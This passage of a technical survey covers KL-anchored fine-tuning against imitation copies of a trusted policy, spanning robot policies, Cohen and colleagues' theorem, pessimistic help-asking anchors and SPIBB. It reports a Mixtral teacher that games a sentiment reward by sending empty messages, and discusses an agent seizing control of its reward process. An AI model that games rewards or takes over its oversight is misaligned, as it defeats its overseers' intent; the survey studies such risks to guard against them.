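Heavier-tailed distributions weaken the penalty. For a Laplace distribution with scale b, the penalty's slope at λ = 1 is 1/b, however far the action is from the centre. Shrinking b from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the slope from 10 to 100, whereas the same change in a Gaussian's standard deviation raises it from 30 to 3,000 in the earlier example. But a network that predicts b can still make b too small away from the data, just as it can with σ₀. Training with a Laplace anchor did slightly better than an algorithm with no demonstrations on a simulated four-legged robot, but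 learned nothing useful on the hand-manipulation tasks.

Watson and colleagues approximate the Gaussian process with HetStat, a network that needs less computation. It has a wide final layer with a periodic activation function, and its predictions return approximately to a chosen starting distribution away from the data. When they anchored the policy to a uniform distribution, which is wide everywhere, the policy diverged during fine-tuning. Anchoring it to the HetStat clone, which is narrow only near the demonstrations, reduced the problem.

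### Does the problem persist in newer robot policies?

Many recent robot policies are vision–language–action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. They often generate the movements by diffusion or flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. Such a policy can represent several distinct ways of doing a task and has no single σ₀ that might collapse. A narrow anchor would still produce a very large KL divergence, but the evidence is mixed on whether these policies become narrow in unfamiliar states.

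Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, derive the divergence between two flow-matching policies. Let s run from 0, pure noise, to 1, a finished action, and let u₁ and u₂ be the directions in which the two policies move a partly formed action. Then

KL(1||2) = ∫₀¹ s/(1 − s) · E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds,

where the average is over partly formed actions from the first policy. The weight s/(1 − s) grows without limit as the noise disappears. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the integral comes to Δ²/(2σ²), so the 1/σ² growth from the earlier formula returns. With Δ = 0.3 and σ = 0.01, this is 450 nats. A sum over ten evenly spaced steps, s = 0 to 0.9, gives only about 9, so a penalty estimated in this way could hide much of the explosion.

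In *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty*, Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sampled actions from π0.5, a widely used vision–language–action model, using different starting noise. In unfamiliar situations, such as after an unexpected collision, the actions scattered widely instead of collapsing. However, the plots show selected examples, and Rao and colleagues also note that flow policies can produce smooth, plausible movements after misunderstanding the scene.

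A wider test suggests that the spread of a policy's actions is only a rough guide to how well its training covers a situation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße et al., 2026) compares several uncertainty scores for SmolVLA, a smaller model, on ten simulated household tasks. The spread of the model's sampled actions had a rank correlation of 0.43 with its failures across tasks, while a Gaussian-process variance computed from its internal representations of the training demonstrations reached 0.77. The spread would probably have done better if it grew reliably in unfamiliar states.

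Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* that cloned diffusion policies can also be too narrow where demonstrations are scarce. Their method adds noise to the demonstrated actions during cloning, and adds more in states where an ensemble of predictors, trained on resampled demonstrations, disagrees. They compared policies from ordinary cloning, cloning with the same amount of noise in every state, and their method across 16 simulated tasks. All three initially had success rates of 21% to 24%. They then improved each policy by sampling several actions at every step and taking the one with the highest value, as learned from 2,000 practice episodes. This raised success to 36% with ordinary cloning, 48% with uniform noise, and 63% with their method. The method changes the starting policy and involves no KL anchor, but as in the door experiment, extra width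 helped more when it depended on the state. The result also shows that ensembles can supply useful uncertainty estimates, although those of Rudner and colleagues did not.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent descendant of the Gaussian-process anchor. The method leaves π0.5 unchanged and trains a small HetStat policy alongside it, cloned from the demonstrations. The robot executes the average of the two models' actions, and a KL penalty keeps the small policy near its original clone. On six simulated tasks, this was the only method tested that never fell below π0.5's starting performance, and it raised success at threading, a precise insertion task, from 14% to 92%. A real robot trained this way pushed a cube along a track nearly perfectly after about 28 minutes of practice.

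These gains cannot all be due to the anchor's variance. One baseline used the same HetStat policy and pretraining without the KL penalty. It did much worse, but it was also trained with a simple reward for finishing the task instead of the learned reward. Scherer and colleagues made almost no progress on a long nut-assembly task, and they warn that the method is limited when the clone is weak or has learned the demonstrators' bad habits.

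The variance that Keller and colleagues compute could in principle widen the anchor of a large model directly, because it works on internal representations instead of raw images. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 39 minutes for the disagreement between two policies. So far they have used the variance to decide when a robot should ask for help and which demonstrations to collect, not to set a KL penalty. It distinguished well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones much better than it ranked situations within a task, and counting the demonstrations for each task predicted failures at least as well as the variance did.

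## When the copy allows what the trusted policy would never do

A copy that spreads its probability widely where it has little data avoids exploding penalties, but it also gives some probability to actions the trusted policy would never take. Cohen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can exploit this probability even when the copy is very good. They prove that a policy anchored to an idealized imitator can achieve almost the highest possible reward at a limited total KL divergence, and that extra demonstrations raise this limit extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a language model to look for a similar effect, and proposed an anchor that asks for help when unsure.

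### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out every action that the trusted policy would avoid.
2. Reinforcement learning can make an action common even if the imitator gives it little probability.
3. Policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions.
4. An imitator that favours simple explanations is slow to rule out behaviour with a short description.

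An imitator can be slow to rule out an action that the trusted policy never takes. Suppose the imitator initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the action's probability. After n decisions without the action, it estimates that probability as 1/(n + 2). Taking the action once then incurs a KL penalty of ln(n + 2), which is 6.9 nats after a thousand decisions and only twice that, 13.8 nats, after a million. The penalty can be even lower in a new situation, where the earlier decisions are weaker evidence.

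The amplification in the second premise follows from the closed-form solution, which earlier turned a probability of 0.1% into 96%.

High-reward behaviour can have a short description because a program can specify a goal and a search procedure instead of listing actions. For example, "search for the moves most likely to win" is a short description of how a strong chess program produces intricate play. Cohen and colleagues are mainly concerned with an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of the process that issues it. If only strategies like this achieve nearly maximal reward, any KL limit that allows nearly maximal reward also allows them.

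### Bayesian mixtures and description length

A Bayesian imitator starts with a set of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each model ν a prior weight w(ν). After each recorded action, it multiplies every model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. Its own prediction is the weighted average

copy(a|h) = Σ w(ν|h)·ν(a|h),

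where h is the history so far. A candidate keeps some weight unless it gave zero probability to something that happened.

The prior weights in the theorem depend on description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture that includes every computable model and gives a program of length ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight.

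### The theorem

The trusted policy takes the first actions in one long episode, and the tuned policy takes over later. Let E be an event that happens for the first time at time t. For any target v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy exceeds v from that point on and satisfies

KL(policy||copy) < Δ·ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·P) + d.

The divergence covers all the remaining actions, under whichever observations make it largest. The four terms in Δ are as follows:

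- K(U) is the complexity of the utility function that training maximizes. For a plain sum of rewards, this is very small.
- K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event.
- K(v·P) is the complexity of the target multiplied by P, the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far. The search needs this number to know when it has found a good enough policy. Since v can be any value below the maximum, it is often possible to choose one that makes the product simple.
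- d is a constant for the fixed parts of the program, which are a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

(The published statement divides Δ by log 2, but the proof gives the smaller bound used here.) Δ does not depend on what the trusted policy would do after E.

For every candidate model, the proof constructs a second version that makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and predicts that policy's actions. The second version's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Demonstrations from before E cannot change this ratio, because the two versions give every action the same probability until then. So when E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the mixture's weight is on models that predict the high-reward policy. The copy therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times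 the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, and the log ratio of the policy's probability to the copy's never exceeds Δ·ln 2.

The total KL penalty stays bounded as the number of actions grows because the copy conditions on what the tuned policy has already done. Suppose a copy puts weight 0.001 on a teacher who never speaks and 0.999 on a teacher who is silent in 1% of turns. The first silent turn adds 4.5 nats, the second 2.3 and the third 0.09, because each silence shifts weight towards the teacher who never speaks. The total never exceeds ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats. If the copy instead gave silence the same 1.1% probability at every turn, a hundred silent turns would add 451 nats.

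A fixed penalty weight does not prevent such a switch either. The switch adds to the KL divergence only once, but the extra reward keeps accumulating over a long episode, and the switch is worthwhile once that reward exceeds λ times the added divergence.

Total variation distance would be a worse constraint than KL. It measures how much probability a policy moves, regardless of how unlikely the favoured actions were under the anchor. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the reward, even when the anchor is the trusted policy. A KL limit at least rules out actions that are impossible under the anchor.

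### Why more demonstrations help so little

The number of demonstrations does not appear in Δ and matters only through K(E), because simple events are less likely to be new when the history is long. But the arrival of the current time step is a fairly simple event that is always new. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits plus a small overhead, so going from a million steps to a billion adds only about 10 bits, or 7 nats.

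Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about the simplest new event at any future time. Its complexity grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity, including log log t, because some enormous numbers, such as 10^100, have very short descriptions. An agent with no time limit could imitate the copy until such a time, using almost none of its KL budget, and then switch. An agent with a limited lifetime may never reach that time, so the logarithmic estimate is more relevant to it. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

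This does not imply that an imitator is dangerous on its own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that it would be. One is that "accomplish X optimally" might be a simpler explanation of human actions, to an imitator, than "accomplish X as a human would". They reply that an imitator advanced enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. They add that a model which predicts human actions in most contexts and optimal ones in a few special contexts would be "curiously cumbersome".

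The theorem's proof uses models of this cumbersome kind, but they need only a tiny weight. If their weight is 2^−100, sampling from the copy would follow them with a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, so this would never happen in practice. But a tuned policy can follow them by adding about 69 nats to its KL divergence from the copy, and a large enough reward can outweigh that penalty.

### A teacher that learns to say nothing

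Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, generated the student's replies. The teacher was a policy built on the same model, with unmodified Mixtral as its anchor. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 from a model that rates how positive a text is. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

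They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it. A low penalty no longer mattered once the teacher had found a high-reward strategy, and a high one stopped it from learning at all. They therefore gave the teacher a hard KL budget for the whole episode, which it could divide among its tokens in any way. During training, the budget rose from zero to 20 nats in three runs and to 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent got much less reward than in the others.

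With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with empty messages too, which earned a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns take up few tokens, so the teacher could collect this reward many times in one transcript. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages, because after those Mixtral assigned high probability to more of them.

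With a KL budget of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all of it on the same switch, but it maintained the silence less reliably and had too little left to change the spacing.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
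|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat teacher | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat teacher | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat teacher, 82.3% | 10-nat teacher, 85.7% |

### Total and per-token divergence

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the teachers on transcripts of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token but did not make the teachers' behaviour more ordinary. The 10-nat teachers left about the same share of their messages empty as before, and the 20-nat teachers left a larger share empty. Teachers with a budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens left a larger share empty than teachers with 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both budgets average 0.039 nats per token.

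The longer transcripts contained more text from after the switch, but the switch required no more KL divergence than before. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider total KL divergence. A per-token average is misleading when a few high-divergence tokens can change the rest of the response, because the average falls as the response gets longer even if the behaviour does not improve.

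### How far the theory and experiment go

The theorem does not explain why budgets as small as 10 and 20 nats failed. They correspond to values of Δ of about 14 and 29 bits, too few to encode a search procedure in any ordinary programming language. The theorem is more relevant to loose limits over long lifetimes. At 0.05 nats per token, an agent that produces a million tokens in one continuous history could accumulate 50,000 nats, enough for any switch with Δ below about 72,000 bits, or 9 kilobytes of program.

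Solomonoff induction is also an idealization that no computer can run. It weighs programs by length and ignores running time, so an exhaustive search that takes billions of years gets as much weight as a quick rule of the same length. A neural network has too little computation per token to carry out such a search. Restricting the candidates to fast programs would also exclude the exhaustive search, although a quicker, less thorough one might remain. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealization as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning leads to trouble, developers should be wary as real systems come closer to it.

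The experiment shows that a policy can push a real language model into a simple, unusual pattern, and that continuing the pattern then adds little to the KL penalty. It does not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence is simple and probably earned close to the highest possible reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that being optimal is not what makes it simple.

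No one measured the teacher agent's distance from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict, either. Cohen and colleagues argue that fewer than one in 22,000 conversations in the training data have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to statements such as "I didn't want to bother you." Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the agent is more than 10 nats from the human source. This is a plausible guess about the data, which could include worksheets or damaged transcripts with blank turns. The calculation also assumes that the agent always behaves this way. If it did so in only half its conversations, the rate in the data would have to be below about one in two billion to guarantee a distance of more than 10 nats. Repeating the experiment with a model trained to copy a known source model, a setup LeBrun and colleagues used to study sentence probabilities, would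 settle the question.

The evidence comes from one model, one task and six analysed runs. Leaving out the seventh run is reasonable for studying strongly optimized policies, but it makes the results less reliable for estimating how often training with 10 nats leads to silence. Cohen and colleagues did not compare copies trained on different amounts of data, so their prediction that more data helps very little remains untested in this setting.

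It is also unclear how much uncertainty a good imitator must keep in new situations. If a reward model can generalize from familiar outcomes to unfamiliar ones, a model of normal behaviour may too. The theorem does not rule this out for any particular neural network. But good average generalization would not be enough, because optimization pushes the policy toward cases where the reward is high and the copy is too permissive.

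### A pessimistic anchor

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over candidate models with the lowest plausible estimate, an idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper ranks the models by current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the leftover is the probability that the imitator has the demonstrator act instead.

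The following example has three plausible models with equal weights.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.400 | 0.499 | 0.298 | 0.399 | 0.298 |
| C | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0 | 0.202 |

If action C's reward is 10 higher than the others', tuning against the average at λ = 1 raises its probability to about 96%, as in the earlier example. Tuning against the minimum keeps its probability at zero, because one plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it zero probability.

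If the trusted policy is among the plausible models, the minimum cannot exceed the trusted policy's probability for any action. This is the c = 1 case of the earlier bound, in which a KL budget against the copy is at least as strict as one against the trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the trusted policy stays among the plausible models at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times its prior weight. With a prior weight of one in a million and δ = 1%, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

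The guarantee requires the set of candidate models to include the trusted policy exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic for human demonstrators and that they have no general method for estimating the prior weight needed to choose α. A smaller α is safer, but it retains more candidate models and so leads to more requests for help.

An anchor like this can also assign too little probability to the available actions for any policy to stay within the budget. In the extreme case, every action has a minimum probability of zero. The tuned policy must therefore be able to decline to act, ideally with a human ready to take over. Designers can discourage unnecessary refusals by giving zero utility to any episode the policy leaves unfinished.

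### How often it would ask for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a limit on requests for help. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A|·α⁻³·(24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight on the demonstrator's policy. The sum runs over all future time, so a finite limit means that requests become rare. They need not stop, however. If the probability of asking were 1/√t, the sum of its cubes would be only about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and many more after that.

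The paper illustrates the method with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million models of how the agent picks four features of each restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching the agent's usual pattern. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Only three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, so the number of requests is about 4% of the number of recommendation steps.

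The theorem is far too loose to predict this result. Its limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ with equal prior weights and the simulation's α of 10⁻¹⁴, but the sum could not have exceeded 32,768 in any run, even if the imitator had requested help at every step. The theorem also covers only an imitator acting alone. A policy that pursues reward may visit states where the models' predictions still differ, so it could need help more often.

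In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum discussion of the method, one commenter constructed a case in which the number of requests must grow in proportion to 1/w. There are N candidate models, only one of them correct, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the other decisions, all but one of the wrong models predict the correct action, and the other treats that action as catastrophic. Every decision looks the same to the imitator because one model disagrees with all the others, so it must make a request every time. If the true model has a tiny prior weight, the number of requests could be astronomical.

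Cohen replied that this is unlikely at the start, because most wrong models would mispredict ordinary observations and quickly lose weight. The important quantity would then be the true model's weight relative to that of models that predict well until a mistake would do serious damage. Another participant sketched a method for deterministic demonstrators that needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ requests, where ε is an upper limit on the total prior weight of these malign models and δ is a lower limit on that of the true one. The first commenter accepted the calculation but thought ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. No one has a reliable way to estimate this ratio for a modern language model.

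### Towards a practical version

Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic anchor they proposed because they had no tractable way to approximate it. The anchor needs a weighted collection of alternative models, but ordinary training produces only one network. An ensemble of networks might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where errors could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important possibility. If all the networks make the same mistake, taking the minimum across them does not remove it.

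Besides the ensembles whose variance collapsed away from the demonstrations, *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) reports a case in robot control where disagreement was a poor warning signal. The method trains several clones and penalizes a learner when the clones disagree by more than a threshold. For learners with one type of action distribution, the disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so they received a positive reward almost everywhere.

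The closest practical relative of the pessimistic imitator is a sampling method from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It combines k existing models, at least s of which should be safe, though it does not need to know which ones. In each round, it draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that output) / (average of all k probabilities).

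If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains. Its probability of producing an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models.

With s = 1 and R = 1, this reproduces the minimum rule exactly. In the three-model example, it abstains 20.2% of the time. With three rounds, it abstains 0.8% of the time and still never produces action C, but other rare outputs can become up to three times as likely as under the most cautious model. The guarantee is relative to the trained models, not the human demonstrator, so it does not help if every model is too permissive.

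Kalai and colleagues tested the method on image generation, using two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in its images. With s = 2, the method returned no hidden numbers across 30 prompts, and the abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. They call this a sanity check, since the hidden-number source was easy to distinguish by its probabilities. Long text would be harder, because even safe language models may rarely give high probability to the same complete response. Length is also a problem for a rule that works token by token. If it leaves 1% of the probability unused at each token, and so asks for help 1% of the time, it will finish a 200-token response without asking only 13% of the time.

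Other recent work makes related ideas more practical but does not supply a pessimistic anchor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor about unfamiliar states and reuses the answers in similar ones. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward relative to the mentor and its rate of requests both tend to zero, even if some errors are irreversible and there are infinitely many states. But the upper bound on the total shortfall grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that bound is more than half of T, ignoring constants.

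*POETS* (2026) trains a set of language-model policies that share most of their network, using close to the usual amount of memory and computation. This suggests that running several policies at once can be practical. However, these policies represent uncertainty about the reward and share a single anchor, while a pessimistic version would need several plausible anchors.

*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) adjusts the penalty according to how certain the pretrained model is, to encourage exploration at important tokens. This improved on the standard penalty in arithmetic tasks, but the method does not account for uncertainty about the model itself or address overconfidence. It also has a different aim from a pessimistic anchor, which becomes stricter when plausible models disagree.

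Even a tractable pessimistic anchor would rule out some useful plans. A new treatment for malaria, for example, might require steps that no human demonstrator would have taken, and people may be better at recognizing a good result than at showing how to reach it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their proposal could limit the potential of superhuman systems. They expect it to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", with humans available whenever the system declines to act.

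## Safe improvement over a baseline estimated from data

Earning at least as much reward as the trusted policy is a more modest goal than ruling out every action that policy would avoid. It is the goal of safe policy improvement in offline reinforcement learning, where the trusted policy is called the baseline. Most of the theory assumes finitely many states and actions, which makes it possible to calculate how much reward a learner might lose by using a copy of the baseline instead of the real one.

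### The guarantee

Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π in the real environment, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. A learning algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if

P(J(new) ≥ J(trusted) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the tolerated loss and δ is the tolerated chance of a larger one. The criterion concerns only average reward, so the new policy may do things the trusted policy never does.

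The simplest approach is to estimate the environment's transitions and rewards by counting, then find the best policy for that model. This often fails because an action that someone tried once, with a lucky outcome, looks excellent.

### SPIBB

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the SPIBB algorithm, which counts how often each state–action pair occurs in the data. If a pair occurs fewer than N∧ times, the new policy keeps the trusted baseline policy's probability for it. In each state, the algorithm gives the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough data. It then updates the value estimates and repeats until the policy stops changing.

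For example, suppose the trusted policy takes actions A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. In 40 recorded visits to the state, the actions occur 20, 17, 3 and 0 times, and the threshold is 7. SPIBB keeps C at 0.10 and D at 0.05, and moves the other 0.85 to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value.

SPIBB allows a high reward to make a rare action common only if the data contain enough examples of that action, whereas a KL penalty allows it regardless. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but not raise it. The variant has no safety guarantee, but in their experiments it was safer than the original and usually earned more reward.

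For SPIBB itself, they prove a tolerated loss of

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ))·√((2/N∧)·log(2|X||A|2^|X|/δ)) − (estimated improvement),

where V_max is a limit on the size of the total reward, |X| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. The guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, applied the formula to a simulated boat near a waterfall, with 25 states and 5 actions. They wanted a guarantee that the new policy would score at most 8 points below the trusted policy's 29.5. With δ = 0.05, this requires about 2.1 million examples of a pair before SPIBB may change it. (They give 1.8 million, which corresponds to δ = 0.95.) Even then, the guaranteed score is 21.5, barely above the 20.7 that random actions earn. The thresholds that worked best in their experiments were 7 and 10, far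 too low for the theorem to say anything useful.

Later work has reduced the amount of data needed. *More for Less* (2023) proves tighter guarantees without changing the algorithm, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known structure in the environment.

### Soft-SPIBB

SPIBB either freezes an action's probability or leaves it free to change completely. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this rule with a budget for each state x:

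Σ e(x,a)·|new(a|x) − trusted(a|x)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and e(x,a) measures uncertainty about the pair. Since e shrinks in proportion to 1/√N(x,a), an action with 400 examples can change ten times as much as one with 4 for the same share of the budget. On both randomly generated problems and a helicopter simulation, Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on average and in the worst runs.

Its original safety proof has a gap, however. The proof assumes that the average uncertainty about the next state–action pair is less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one. Scholl and colleagues give a counterexample in which one action leads to each of n end states with equal probability. Each end state gets only some of the visits, so the average uncertainty about the end states is at least √n times the uncertainty about the action. With two end states, the assumption fails for any γ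 above 0.71. In tests on random problems, they found no case where it held with γ above 0.6.

The repaired algorithm adds the constraint that, in every state, the new policy's actions must be at least as good on average as the trusted policy's, judging by the returns in the data. It has a valid proof and performed almost as well as the original.

### Using a copy of the baseline

SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB both need the trusted policy's probabilities, which are often unavailable. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, therefore used a copy based on counts:

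copy(a|x) = N(x,a)/N(x) if state x occurs in the data, and 1/|A| otherwise.

This copy can miss rare actions in a recorded state but never adds new ones. In an unrecorded state, it chooses uniformly at random, so if one of four actions is disastrous, it would take that action 25% of the time.

To see what the copy costs, Simão and colleagues split the change in performance into two parts:

J(new) − J(trusted) = [J(new) − J(copy)] + [J(copy) − J(trusted)].

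The first bracket is the improvement over the copy, which the learning algorithm controls. The other is the difference between the copy and the trusted policy, and it is negative when the copy performs worse. If an algorithm has a tolerated loss of ζ with the true baseline, their theorem gives a tolerated loss of

ζ + (2R_max/(1 − γ))·√((3|X||A| + 4·log(1/δ′))/(2N))

with the copy. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′, where δ′ allows for errors in the copy, R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward, and N is the number of recorded episodes.

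The extra term is large in practice. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the maximum return is 10, and the term is about 3.5 for 10,000 episodes and 0.35 for a million. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 12 million episodes. Longer episodes do not help, because the bound depends on the number of independent episodes, not the number of decisions. The term also grows with the square root of the number of actions, whereas SPIBB's bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

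No setting of N∧ or ε reduces the extra term. If N∧ is so high that SPIBB cannot change anything, the new policy is the copy and has the copy's full shortfall. A very large λ in a KL penalty has the same effect. Simão and colleagues point out that some such term is unavoidable. Without it, one could take an empty dataset, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and expect a guaranteed improvement over that policy.

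### Weak points in the proof

Simão and colleagues bound the improvement over the copy by treating the copy as if it had generated the data. They justify this by noting that the dataset is more likely under the copy than under the trusted policy. But the original guarantee is for a baseline that exists before the data, and the copy is calculated from the data, so the higher likelihood does not by itself show that the guarantee applies to the copy.

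The bound on the copy's shortfall compares how often each policy visits each state–action pair. Write d for these discounted visit frequencies. The shortfall is at most R_max times the total absolute difference between d(copy) and d(trusted), and by the triangle inequality

‖d(copy) − d(trusted)‖ ≤ ‖d(trusted) − d(data)‖ + ‖d(copy) − d(data)‖.

A standard concentration bound covers the distance between the trusted policy and the data, because the trusted policy generated the episodes independently. It does not apply to the distance between the copy and the data. Simão and colleagues argue that the copy is positively correlated with the data, so it should be closer to the data than to an independent dataset of the same size. They then use the same bound for this second distance, which gives the factor of 2.

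This is plausible, but they do not prove it. In a one-step problem with a single starting state, the copy reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, so the distance is zero. Over longer episodes, the data also reflect chance events in the environment, which the copy does not reproduce. The copy may also reach unrecorded states and act randomly there. Correlation probably reduces the distance in most cases, but a complete proof would need an inequality that covers these effects.

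One alternative is an identity from Nadjahi and colleagues' work that expresses the shortfall in terms of the copy's errors in the states the copy visits. Using it avoids the correlation argument but requires a bound on the copy's errors in states with little or no data.

Zang and colleagues bound the shortfall for copies that use learned representations, such as neural networks. The bound is the sum of the copy's average error on the recorded states, a measure of the model class's complexity, and a term that shrinks with the number of recorded decisions. It assumes these decisions are independent samples, and the average error depends on the trusted policy's true probabilities, which the dataset does not contain.

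The theorem for estimated baselines also assumes that the algorithm is safe when given the true baseline. SPIBB meets this condition, but the original Soft-SPIBB has no valid proof that it does.

### Why a copy sometimes did better

Simão and colleagues first tested copies of the baseline policy on random problems with 50 states and 4 actions. They used datasets of 10 to 2,000 episodes and repeated each setting 250,000 times. An episode ended when the policy reached a goal worth 1 point, so no policy could score more than 1. Even with 2,000 episodes, the theorem's extra term would be about 7.8 at γ = 0.9. Because this exceeds the maximum score, the theorem guarantees nothing here.

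The actual results were much better. On average, both algorithms scored slightly higher with the copy than with the true baseline, even though the copy by itself performed slightly worse on small datasets. But with few episodes, the worst 1% of SPIBB runs using the copy did about as badly as the worst copies. They needed about 100 episodes to catch up with SPIBB using the true baseline.

Simão and colleagues attribute the higher average to the learner's ability to choose its route. By chance, the copy takes good actions more often than the trusted policy in some states and less often in others. The learner can head for the states where the copy is better and avoid those where it is worse. Suppose two routes are each worth 0.5 under the trusted policy, while under the copy each is independently worth 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. A learner that picks the better route earns 0.55 on average.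 This gain depends on identifying the better route, and the learner has little data in the states where the copy's errors are largest.

Selection may also help, because an action is more likely to fall below SPIBB's threshold if it happened to occur less often than expected. On average, the copy therefore underestimates the probabilities of the actions that SPIBB freezes. In the four-action example, the copy's probabilities for A, B, C and D are 0.50, 0.425, 0.075 and 0. SPIBB now keeps C at 0.075 and D at 0, so it can move 0.925 to the better of A and B instead of 0.85. The missing probability helps if the frozen actions are mostly mistakes, but does harm if they include a rare, valuable precaution.

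### The helicopter experiment

The copies had no such advantage in the helicopter task. The state is a continuous position and velocity, and the policy chooses among nine combinations of thrust. It loses a point for flying too fast and earns up to 10 for exiting near one corner of the area. Simão and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of each size and compared two copies. One was a neural network trained to predict the recorded actions. The other counted recorded actions in nearby states, weighting closer states more heavily.

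The table gives average scores, with the share of policies that beat the trusted policy's average in brackets.

| Policy | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Neural copy | 1.47 (0.2%) | 1.88 (3.2%) |
| Count-based copy | 1.22 (0%) | 1.26 (0%) |
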